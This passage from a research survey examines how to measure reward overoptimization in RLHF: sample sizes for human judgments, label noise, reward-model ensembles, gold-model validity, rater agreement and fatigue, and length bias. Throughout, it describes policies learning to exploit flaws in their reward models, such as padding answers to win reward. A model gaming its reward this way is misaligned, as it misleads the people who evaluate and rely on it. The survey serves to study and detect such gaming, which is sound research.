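Putting this into the earlier power formula, $n \approx 2.63/\delta^2$, gives

$$n \approx \frac{42}{\beta^2 x^4}$$

Halving the distance from the peak multiplies the required judgments by 16. The table illustrates this with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, which put the peak at $d = 2$, or about 150 draws. The costs use AlpacaFarm's price of $0.30 a judgment.

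| Draws | Distance past the peak ($x$) | Loss in score | Later policy's win rate against the peak policy | Judgments for 90% power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 430 | 0.25 | 0.016 | 49.6% | 172,000 | $52,000 |
| 1,400 | 0.5 | 0.063 | 48.4% | 10,800 | $3,200 |
| 22,000 | 1 | 0.25 | 43.8% | 680 | $200 |

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real model. The calculation assumes that human raters share the gold model's standard, that their judgments are independent and include no ties, and that the researchers know where the peak is. It also assumes that every pair of answers differs in quality by the average amount, and that one point of gold score equals one unit on the Bradley-Terry scale. But Gao and colleagues rescaled their gold scores to have a variance of 1. If one of their points were worth two Bradley-Terry units, small margins would double and the required number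 of judgments would fall to about a quarter.

The fourth power does not depend on that conversion, because nearly any smooth curve is approximately quadratic around its peak. The loss is therefore roughly proportional to $x^2$, and the number of judgments to $1/x^4$. The formula for reinforcement learning peaks at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the loss just past the peak is about $\beta x^2/2d^*$, so it follows the same rule.

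A decline that takes 172,000 judgments to detect may be too small to matter to users, but it limits what a study can claim, because a few hundred raters can't distinguish a policy just past its peak from one that has stopped changing. Researchers who want to show that a mitigation works should therefore continue training well beyond the point where the unmitigated policy peaks, because any failure there should be large enough for people to notice.

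### Noise in training labels and noise in evaluation

To make experiments cheaper, Dubois and colleagues built a pool of 13 simulated annotators by prompting three OpenAI models in different ways. When the pool labeled training data, they flipped 25% of its verdicts at random. Policies trained on these labels improved and then declined, as they had with human labels. When a single GPT-4 prompt replaced the pool in both training and evaluation, win rates did not decline. Yet that prompt's verdicts had matched the majority of three people 65% of the time, almost as often as another person's did (66%). A judge that matches people on individual pairs can therefore still mislead researchers about how far a policy can be optimized.

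In further tests, most of the difference came from the flipped training labels. The pool of 13 without flips produced no overoptimization in best-of-n. The tests covered flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and 25% was the lowest that produced overoptimization.

Noise therefore has different effects in training and in evaluation. Errors in the training labels make the reward model less accurate, and optimization then favors answers that the reward model overrates. This makes the policy worse, and careful evaluation afterwards cannot repair it. Random errors in evaluation don't change the policy, and more judgments can overcome them. Dubois and colleagues left the flips out of their evaluations because uniform noise does not change how models rank. If a research team uses the same careless raters for both training and evaluation, the raters' errors make overoptimization more likely and also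 harder to see.

Human ratings give some support to the claim that noisy training labels do harm. Crowdworkers preferred a PPO policy trained on the single GPT-4 prompt's labels over text-davinci-003 50% of the time, compared with 43% for the best PPO policy trained on the noisy pool's labels. The difference is almost three standard errors. However, the pool included weaker models than GPT-4, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise.

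Noise is probably not the whole explanation for overoptimization with human labels. Dubois and colleagues measured how often one judgment differed from the majority of three others. The rate was 35% for people, 26% for the simulated pool without label flips and 43% with them, so the simulation that reproduced overoptimization was noisier than the people it imitated. If errors are independent and equally likely on every pair, flipping about 12% of the simulated labels would produce the human rate, which is less than the 17.5% at which the simulated policies still showed no overoptimization. Human labels may also bias a reward model in consistent ways, for instance if people prefer longer responses.

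Overoptimization can also occur without label noise. The gold model in Gao and colleagues' experiments labeled every pair without random error, and the policies still overoptimized. The policies that improved steadily under GPT-4's labels might have declined with stronger optimization or a smaller reward model, so their improvement doesn't guarantee that clean labels prevent overoptimization.

### Mitigations tested against a gold model

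Coste and colleagues included label noise in their test of reward model ensembles. They trained five reward models on the same data, with different random seeds, and combined the five scores in three ways. Mean optimization uses the average. Worst-case optimization uses the lowest score, so an answer must satisfy all five models. Uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

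$$R(x,y) = \bar r(x,y) - \lambda \operatorname{Var}_i\big[r_i(x,y)\big]$$

where $r_i$ is the score from model $i$, $\bar r$ is the average score and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The idea is that an answer that exploits a flaw in one model will often fail to impress the others.

In best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted optimization showed no overoptimization, whether or not 25% of the labels were flipped. Mean optimization overoptimized when the labels were noisy. The ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. In PPO, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted methods reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered its performance.

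These effects are large by the gold model's standard, but a 75% higher gold score does not correspond to any particular human win rate. The experiment also added noise only to the training labels, not to the gold model's scores for the finished answers, so the results cannot show whether human raters would have noticed the improvement.

Coste and colleagues used AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human preferences, as their gold model. Human ratings in AlpacaFarm indicated that its policies had learned to exploit this kind of model. Using it as a judge is safer than training against it directly, because the policy never receives its scores. But the proxy reward models are trained on its labels and can pick up its mistakes, and an ensemble offers little protection against a mistake that all five members share.

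More recent papers have kept the same design. In 2025, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* used an 8-billion-parameter gold model to label the proxies' training data and score the trained policies. The paper says most studies of overoptimization use this setup and cites the "unaffordable" cost of human analysis. It acknowledges that human preferences vary more than a model's and calls for validation in real-world settings. Its own more realistic test used a language model to imitate human behavior. The 2025 importance-sampling paper discussed earlier also relied on a gold model.

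Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed giving less weight to a training update when a small change in the reward model would reverse its direction. They used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard for their smaller policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones. With a 1-billion-parameter summarization policy, the method raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 21% to 60%. People could confirm a difference of that size with a few dozen judgments of each policy, if they shared the gold model's preferences.

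With a 3-billion-parameter policy, the win rates were 91.2% and 89.9%, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs. Detecting it reliably with human raters would take more than 10,000 judgments of each policy. Ono and colleagues also chose the settings for every method by its gold win rate, which treats the methods alike but tunes all of them to score well with the gold model.

A few mitigation papers include human evaluations, which a later section examines. When a paper evaluates a mitigation only with a gold model, the case for that mitigation depends on whether people would agree with the gold model's scores.

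### What links gold scores to human verdicts

AlpacaFarm provides the most direct evidence. Dubois and colleagues ranked their methods once using simulated annotators for both training and evaluation, and again using people for both. The rankings had a correlation of 0.98 across a set of models that included GPT-4, which won 70% of human comparisons, and a base model without fine-tuning, which won 6.5%. The correlation was still high, at 0.94, among the models the team had trained itself, but there were only six of these. The correlations also measure agreement on the order of different methods, whereas a claim that quality did not decline during training compares successive checkpoints of a single policy.

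Simulated and human verdicts agreed less closely on policies trained entirely in simulation. According to the simulated annotators, PPO raised the win rate from 36.7% to 46.8%. When people judged the best PPO policy trained on simulated preferences, it won 43% of comparisons, against 44% for the model it started from. If the researchers had relied on the simulated annotators alone, they would have reported a 10-point improvement that did not appear in the human judgments.

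Reward models may also agree with labelers on fewer individual pairs as optimization proceeds. Stiennon and colleagues found that their larger reward model agreed with labelers on 69.7% of pairs written by the supervised model, but on only 62.3% of pairs written by the optimized policy. Some decline is expected for the larger model because the policy was optimized against it, but agreement also fell from 67.5% to 57.4% for a smaller reward model that had the same training data and was not used to optimize the policy.

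The pairs may have become harder to judge. Labelers agreed with one another on 70.8% of the supervised model's pairs and 60.4% of the optimized policy's, although the second figure has a standard error of almost 6 points. The larger reward model still agreed with labelers about as well as they agreed with one another. These results mean we cannot assume that a gold model agrees with people as well on optimized text as on ordinary text, but they do not show that it fails on optimized text.

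Even a well-measured agreement rate may not show how well a gold model tracks human preferences once optimization begins. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels, then used each in turn as the gold standard for the other nine. More accurate proxies generally produced better policies, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, but proxies of similar accuracy could produce policies that differed considerably in quality. The experiment involved no human judges, so it cannot measure how well any gold model represents people. It does suggest that two candidate gold models with the same accuracy on human-labeled pairs could differ in how well they track human preferences under optimization.

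A better check would have people rate a few checkpoints along a gold curve, including some well past the predicted peak. At AlpacaFarm's prices, 805 judgments at each of five checkpoints would cost about $1,200. These judgments could show whether a policy that the gold model rates as stable has become much worse, but they could not locate the peak or detect a fall of 2 or 3 points.

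## Repeated ratings: disagreement, inconsistency and fatigue

A human check of a gold curve is weak evidence if different raters would have reached a different result. Two people comparing the same pair of answers often disagree, and one person who compares them twice may change their mind. How this affects a win rate depends on whether the differences come from random mistakes, taste, or something that biases many raters in the same direction, such as fatigue that makes them skim.

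### How often raters agree

Early studies found low agreement. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that its authors agreed with their hired labelers 38% of the time on a sentiment task and 46% on summaries, where guessing would have given 25%. Later projects mostly used two-way choices, where guessing gives 50%. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers closely, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest. These labelers agreed with one another 72% of the time, excluding ties. Ouyang and colleagues found 72.6% agreement among the labelers who produced their training data and 77.3% among a separate group. Only the first group had passed a screening test, so screening did not obviously raise agreement.

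For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic selected crowdworkers for the quality of their dialogues and did not filter them on agreement. Researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time, which Anthropic called poor. *HREF* (2024) collected four verdicts on each pair from people who had judged at least nine of ten easy pairs correctly. Agreement averaged 67.0% and ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task.

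Newer datasets more often report kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. If the two answers win equally often and there are no ties, 63% agreement is a kappa of 0.26 and 72% is 0.44. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual labels behind two datasets whose creators had released only combined verdicts. They calculated a weighted kappa, which penalizes each disagreement in proportion to the square of its size. It was 0.268 for MultiPref, where four raters compared each pair and could declare a tie. It was 0.389 for HelpSteer2, where three to five raters scored each answer separately from 1 to 5 and the difference between the scores served as the preference.

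The developers of these datasets often report much higher agreement. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that kappa for helpfulness scores rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the developers clarified the guidelines, removed untrusted annotators and kept only the three closest scores for each answer. It rose to 0.791 after they dropped the answers that still divided raters. In all, the developers and their contractor excluded about half of the annotations. For a successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.890.

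Filtering alone can produce a figure that high. In the newer dataset, raters chose among six labels (−3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3). The developers kept the three labels that agreed most on each pair and dropped the pair if those three differed by more than 2. If five raters had picked labels at random, at least three would always have favored the same answer. Their labels would have been within 2 of each other, so the rule would never have dropped a pair, and the kept labels would have had a weighted kappa of about 0.89. The real annotators were not guessing, since reward models trained on their labels did well on separate benchmarks. Some pairs also had fewer than five raters. But a kappa calculated after such filtering gives little idea of how often new raters would agree.

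Two 2026 studies of numerical ratings found very different levels of agreement between raters. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had 94 crowdworkers rate chatbot answers from 1 to 100, either as text or as speech. The intraclass correlation for a single rater, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the answers, was 0.24 for text and 0.31 for speech. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.967 between nine annotators who rated 300 answers. Agreement that close is more likely when some answers are plainly bad than when all of them are fluent and similar in quality.

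In the table, a dash means that the figure comes without a rule for ties.

| Source | Task | Raters | Ties | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Choose between two summaries | Trained contractors | Excluded | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Rank 4 to 9 answers | About 40 contractors, plus a separate group | – | 72.6% and 77.3% |
| Anthropic's 2022 paper | Choose the more helpful or more harmful answer | Crowdworkers against researchers | – | About 63% |
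| *HREF* | Compare two answers | Four per pair | – | 67.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref | Compare two answers | Four per pair | Allowed | Weighted kappa 0.268 |
| Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Score each answer from 1 to 5 | Three to five per pair | Equal scores | Weighted kappa 0.389 |
| Wang and colleagues, *HelpSteer3-Preference* | Compare two answers | Three to five per pair, many of them specialists | No tie option | Weighted kappa 0.890 after filtering |
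| Broukhim and colleagues | Rate each answer from 1 to 100 | About nine per answer | Not applicable | Intraclass correlation 0.24 (text), 0.31 (speech) |

Raters also agree less when the two answers are similar. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, agreement ranged from about 85%, when the best raters compared a model's summary with a human-written one, to about 65%, when the weakest raters compared two summaries from the same optimized policy. A test of a mitigation is probably closer to the second case, so a figure from a general preference dataset may overstate how well raters will agree there.

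### What raters disagree about

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the causes of disagreement. They called a pair divided if raters chose different winners and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided. Raters had strong preferences in opposite directions in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers drew up a list of ten causes from 100 divided pairs in each dataset. Disagreement over a pair can have several causes.

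| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt allows more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal | Whether safety concerns justify refusing | 16% | 0% |
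| Refusal | Whether the model should say it is unable to answer | 4% | 4% |
| Refusal | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal | Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Error | Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from raters' mistakes. The evidence is indirect, because they inferred the causes from the answers. If one answer is six times as long as the other, length is a plausible reason for a split vote, but a rater who lost concentration would also produce one. When three of the researchers independently labeled the causes of disagreement in 50 new pairs from each dataset, their kappa was just under 0.6, so the percentages are approximate.

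Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, and optimization often changes length. People seem to want different amounts of detail, so if an optimized policy writes longer answers, its win rate will depend partly on how many of the hired raters like long answers. The reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested favored one answer about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed, so a policy can get as much reward for a change that many people dislike as for one that raters agree is better.

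### Mistake, taste or no opinion

Some disagreement is clearly error, and discussion can remove it. Stiennon and colleagues' researchers agreed on 65 to 80% of comparisons, depending on the difficulty, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. For *BeaverTails* (2023), annotators labeled answers as harmful or harmless. Agreement in quality checks rose from 60–70% to about 90% over two months as researchers and annotators worked through unclear cases almost daily. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the remaining group. The drop would probably have been larger if the groups had very different standards.

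Increasing agreement between raters can also make their ratings a worse measure of what the researchers wanted to study. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, describe a project in which researchers defined television violence so precisely that their coders agreed closely, but the coders put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Kraus and Kroll propose that the treatment of disagreement should depend on the task. A rater who disagrees with the others about how often a name appears in a document has made a mistake, but raters judging whether a remark is sexist have to draw on their own beliefs and experience, so their disagreement is part of the result.

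In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) note that people asked when Malaysia became independent may reasonably answer 1957, when Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Their study had 20 participants and 107 prompts, each with three answers. Three participants judged the answers to each prompt, marking each answer as acceptable or not. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority. Chua and colleagues take this as evidence that people hold several legitimate viewpoints, which picking a single winning answer conceals.

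The 79% is weak support for that view. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted that share at random, at least two answers would have won a majority on about 80% of prompts. The figure therefore mainly shows that participants were willing to accept most answers. Their written explanations, some of which referred to local customs or history, are better evidence of different viewpoints. Acceptance is also a weaker judgment than preference, because someone who accepts two answers may still like one of them more.

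A rater may also have no real opinion and choose only because the task requires a choice. Each of these explanations gives a reported win rate of 60% a different meaning:

- If every pair has a better answer and raters pick the wrong one a quarter of the time, the model's answer is really better on 70% of pairs. More careful raters would record a higher win rate.
- If raters have stable tastes, the 60% is already correct for that group of people. More careful raters would not change it, but a different group might.
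- If half the verdicts are coin flips from people who have no preference, the model wins 70% of the verdicts that reflect one. In the other half of cases, the choice of model does not matter to the rater.

The explanation also determines whether to use majority votes, which remove errors but exaggerate differences in taste. If 60% of people prefer the mitigated model's answer on every prompt, the model will win about 65% of majority votes among three raters and 73% among nine.

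Raters can disagree about individual cases and still support the same overall conclusion. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) studied the phrase "rather than" in research papers. Two of the researchers judged sentences without knowing where they came from. Each found about one in ten uses in 2026 papers annoying, but they seldom chose the same ones. Both still found annoying uses far more common in 2026 papers than in those from 2019. The same can happen when raters compare two models and disagree about many of the pairs.

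### The same rater asked twice

Researchers need to show raters the same pair again to separate each rater's inconsistency from differences between raters. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, only one of which drew on stored personal information. Ten of them returned three days later and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% when the first preference had been strong and 59% when it had been slight.

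The sample is small, so the 95% interval around 68% is wide, running from about 57% to 78%. It would be wider still if it accounted for the judgments coming from only ten people. The gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. A rater who called the answers "about the same" the second time also counted as changing her mind, so the rate of outright reversals may have been below 32%.

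Intra-rater consistency limits how well different raters can agree. For a given pair, let $p$ be the probability that a rater chooses the first answer, and let $x = 2p - 1$, which is 0 for a coin flip and 1 or −1 for complete certainty. If her two verdicts are independent, then

$$\text{same rater twice: } \tfrac12\big(1+\mathbb{E}[x^2]\big), \qquad \text{two raters: } \tfrac12\big(1+\mathbb{E}[x x']\big)$$

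where $x'$ belongs to a second rater from the same pool. The average of $xx'$ can equal the average of $x^2$ but cannot exceed it. Raters who match their own earlier verdicts 68% of the time will therefore agree with one another at most 68% of the time, even if their tastes are identical. The gap between the two rates measures how much people really differ.

Most preference datasets report only agreement between raters. Agreement of 63 or 67% could reflect mostly conflicting tastes or mostly raters who would contradict themselves a few days later. The 68% from the memory study suggests that individual inconsistency could account for much of the disagreement, though it is not a safe benchmark for other tasks. If each pair had a right answer, 68% would correspond to an error rate of 20%. By the formula given earlier, errors at that rate shrink the preference margin by 40% and multiply the required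 sample by about 2.8.

People are more consistent when the question is easier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they rated pairs again after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order, no rating changed by more than one point. Preference ratings are probably less consistent, because a rater has to weigh several qualities against each other and may weigh them differently the next time.

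Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make the broadest case against treating ratings as stable preferences in *Position*. They reanalyzed numerical ratings from PRISM, in which people rated chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. They used a language model's measure of similarity to find pairs of near-duplicate items rated by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if its ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

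The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem because it includes prompts that differed in how harmful they were. Among pairs with the same meaning, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 for harm in one wording and 0 in another. In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent cases involved an identical prompt and answer. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the content gave people no basis for a stable preference. They had selected these cases because the ratings conflicted, so the 44 do not show how often people contradict themselves on identical items.

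Ghafouri and colleagues then examined the effect of removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms. The majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They also say that filtering moved the average rating by 13 points, but in their detailed results, 13.2 points is the gap between the average ratings of the more and less consistent halves of the raters. If the halves supplied similar numbers of ratings, removing one would move the overall average by about 6.6 points.

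The more consistent raters gave higher harm ratings, and Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency pushes the results toward leniency. Part of the pattern may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If consistent and inconsistent raters tend to have different preferences, removing the inconsistent ones from a model comparison also changes whose preferences the win rate represents. Researchers who filter raters should therefore report the win rate before and after filtering.

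Repeated questions can also be used to motivate annotators. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) analyzes contracts that tie an annotator's pay to how often she gives the same verdict on a repeated pair. Such contracts should discourage random clicking, but they would not discourage an annotator from always choosing the longer answer, which is quick and gives the same verdict each time.

### What averaging can recover

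The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how much reliability improves when several people rate each answer. If one rater has reliability $R_1$, the average of $k$ raters has reliability

$$R_k = \frac{kR_1}{1+(k-1)R_1}$$

A value of 0.80 means that the average ratings from two separate panels of that size would correlate at about 0.80. Broukhim and colleagues had about nine raters per answer, and the average ratings had a reliability of 0.81 for speech and 0.74 for text. The table shows the reliability for other numbers of raters, calculated with the formula from their single-rater figures.

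| Raters per answer | Speech | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Published evaluations often use three raters, which leaves a good deal of noise in each answer's score. Reaching a reliability of 0.80 takes about nine raters for speech and 13 for text, although this difference could be due to chance.

These reliabilities are for individual answers, and the difference between two answers' ratings is usually less reliable. For example, if the average ratings have a reliability of 0.80 and the ratings of the two answers to each prompt have a correlation of 0.4, perhaps because some prompts are easy to answer well, the difference has a reliability of only 0.67.

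Averages over many judgments can be very stable even if single judgments are unreliable and raters often disagree. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tests how people react to advertisements in chatbot answers. Its developers repeatedly split their data into random halves and used each half to estimate which ad placements people preferred. These estimates had a reliability of 0.975 for labeled ads and 0.966 for unlabeled ones. According to the formula, raters with a single-rater reliability of 0.31 could reach about 0.97 if each estimate averaged 72 ratings.

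Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common verdict of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If labelers and researchers all make independent errors, often enough to agree with each other 72% of the time, majority voting should raise the figure to about 78%. Independent differences in taste would produce much the same gain, so the result does not show whether error or taste caused the disagreement.

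The formula treats whatever raters have in common as the true score, including any undue preference for longer answers. Raters in Broukhim and colleagues' study tended to rate longer answers higher. Two reliable panels in that study, one for text and one for speech, judged answers with identical wording, but their average ratings favored the same answer on only 53 of 100 prompts, hardly more than chance. A larger panel makes a result easier to repeat under the same conditions, but the result may not hold when the conditions change.

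Having several raters judge each pair is most useful when researchers need to know which answer is better in each case, for example to build a test set. If they want to estimate an overall win rate on a fixed budget, it is usually better to collect judgments on new prompts, as the earlier sample-size calculation showed.

### Order, fatigue and drift

Broukhim and colleagues also tested for order effects and fatigue. Their participants received the two answers one after the other and rated the second slightly higher, by an estimated 2.6 points on the 100-point scale. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the average label was −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3, so annotators had almost no overall preference for either position. For code, the average was −0.128, a small lean toward the first answer that is too large to be chance. Wang and colleagues note that an uneven assignment of models to positions could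 also cause such a lean.

Participants in the speech study rated 20 pairs each, which took about 26 minutes for text and 45 for speech. They worked faster as they went on, especially with text, but their average ratings did not change, so they did not become noticeably harsher or more generous. Broukhim and colleagues interpret the faster pace as greater efficiency rather than declining effort. But tired people may rate more carelessly without changing their average. Testing for that would require repeated pairs, or pairs with a known answer, late in the session.

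*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that quality declined during preference annotation, by 0.08 an hour among annotators who made two-way choices, 0.06 among those who used a five-point scale and 0.03 among those who used the paper's own method. Each group had only five people, so differences between individuals could explain the ranking of the three methods.

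The most detailed record of drift comes from a different kind of labeling, sentiment annotation. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their agreement, measured by kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the students increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, which may be a sign that they were labeling without much thought.

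The cause of the decline is less clear. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labeled within a minute of each other and 0.65 for tweets they labeled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that exams and deadlines led the students to spread out their work in later batches. The time gap therefore rose with the batch number, so their effects are hard to separate. Students who worked at the same moment may also have influenced each other, although they could not see each other's labels. Fatigue might explain some of the fall, but labeling does not always get worse over a long project. *BeaverTails* annotators improved over a similar period with regular feedback.

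Speed was a poor indicator of quality in the Setswana project. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable, and agreement fell most after their pace had leveled off. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse movements to follow how people read answers before choosing between them. It suggests treating repeated rereading as a possible sign of low confidence and unusually fast reading as a possible sign of low quality. Raters in these studies set their own pace, so the results do not show the effect of a strict deadline.

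None of this evidence shows whether fatigue adds noise to pairwise preferences or pushes them in one direction, which depends on how tired raters choose. Suppose a late checkpoint would win 42% of comparisons if every rater read carefully, but a fifth of the verdicts come from raters too tired to do so. If the tired raters always choose the answer on the left and the researchers randomize positions, the recorded win rate will be about 44%, so the decline will look smaller but still be there. If they always choose the longer answer, and the late checkpoint's answer is longer on 80% of prompts, the recorded win rate will be 49.6% and the decline will almost disappear.

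Slow drift can also distort a comparison between checkpoints if raters judge them at different times. The Anthropic team thought the quality of its crowdworkers had probably improved during the project, and noted that this could complicate its evaluation of a training method that used newly collected data. If more careful raters judge the later checkpoints, a change in the win rate could come from the raters rather than the policy. Repeatedly comparing the same two sources of summaries, as Stiennon and colleagues did, can detect a change in the raters. Showing raters outputs from all the checkpoints in random order would keep that change from favoring any checkpoint.

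### Stress and AI assistance

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained stress could shift what raters prefer. A rater in state $s$, such as rested or distressed, prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ with probability $p_s(y \succ y')$. The dataset records the average over all the states that raters were in:

$$\bar p(y \succ y') = \mathbb{E}_s\big[p_s(y \succ y')\big]$$

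If the effects of raters' different states balance out, they act as noise, but if distress is common and usually favors the same kind of answer, it creates a systematic bias. For example, if a quarter of verdicts come from distressed raters, and distress raises a model's win rate in those verdicts by 12 points, the recorded win rate rises by 3 points, even if raters' states are independent of each other. Shared working conditions could also make raters' judgments correlated.

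Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit, with testable predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but they do not measure the effect. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, with less from people who compare ordinary chatbot answers. They suggest that strain could carry over when the same workers do both jobs.

Raters who consult a chatbot could introduce a shared bias more directly. Wang and colleagues let *HelpSteer3-Preference* annotators search the internet but prohibited them from using language models. Researchers cannot tell from the finished labels how often annotators obey this rule. If many of them paste the answers into the same assistant and copy its verdict, agreement will rise and the labels will look more reliable, even though the researchers have collected fewer independent opinions.

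The assistant's choices may also differ from people's in a consistent way. In the memory study, language-model judges chose the personalized answer much more often than the users themselves did, and the basic version matched the users' clear preferences only 59.6% of the time. If raters had relied on such a judge, personalization would have appeared more popular than it was. This would be a particular problem in a test of overoptimization, because researchers use human raters partly to catch the mistakes that automated judges share with the reward model.

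## Experiments on length, style and confidence

If human raters share a reward model's preference for long answers, they are unlikely to notice that a policy has learned to pad its answers. Researchers have looked for such biases by changing an answer's form and seeing whether people's judgments change.

### Reversing which answer is longer

The most direct test of length used practicing lawyers as raters. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to complete 30 legal tasks at an intermediate, good or excellent level. Fifty-one lawyers compared answers of different levels 1,530 times and preferred the higher level 66.9% of the time. But the higher-level answer was also longer in 99.3% of pairs, so the lawyers could have been responding to either quality or length.

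To separate the two, the researchers asked 12 of the lawyers to judge some of their earlier pairs again. The excellent answer stayed the same, but the model rewrote the weaker answer to be longer than the excellent one by about as many words as it had been shorter before. If the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new weaker answer had about 3,000.

| Pair | Judgments | Excellent answer preferred, original lengths | Excellent answer preferred, lengths reversed | Fall in points (95% interval) |
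|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% | 31.7 (14.6 to 46.9) |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% | 19.2 (4.3 to 33.8) |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% | 26.7 (11.3 to 41.1) |

The fall is large, but its size is uncertain. Because the 12 lawyers differed from one another, the overall interval is about twice as wide as it would have been with 300 independent judgments in each round, and 43.7% probably can't be distinguished from an even split.

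Yang and colleagues then divided the original advantage into a part $L$ that goes with length and a remainder $Q$:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Solving these gives 13.3 points for $L$ (95% interval 5.7 to 20.5) and 7.0 points for $Q$ (0.7 to 13.2). Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the excellent answers' 20.3-point advantage, and $Q$ accounts for the remaining 34% (interval 6% to 57%). If the two answers had been equally long, the excellent one would have won an estimated 57% of comparisons.

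This calculation assumes the rewriting changed only the length, but a model that writes 3,000 words instead of 1,000 probably adds some useful analysis. Suppose the added content took a further $c$ points from the excellent answer. The formulas then overstate $L$ by $c/2$ and understate $Q$ by the same amount. If $c$ were 10 points, the true values would be 8.3 for $L$ and 12.0 for $Q$, and length would account for 41% of the advantage. If the extra text made the weaker answers worse, the effect of length would be larger than estimated. The calculation would also attribute any change in the lawyers' standards between the two rounds to length, because all 300 follow-up judgments used rewritten answers.

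In the original comparisons, the size of the length gap made little difference to the lawyers' preferences. They preferred the higher-level answer in 64.0% of the pairs with the smallest gaps (up to 337 words) and 65.7% of those with the largest (962 words or more). Yang and colleagues suggest that raters may respond more to which answer is longer than to how much longer it is. If so, a policy could get most of the benefit of length by writing answers that are only modestly longer.

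### Length against factual errors

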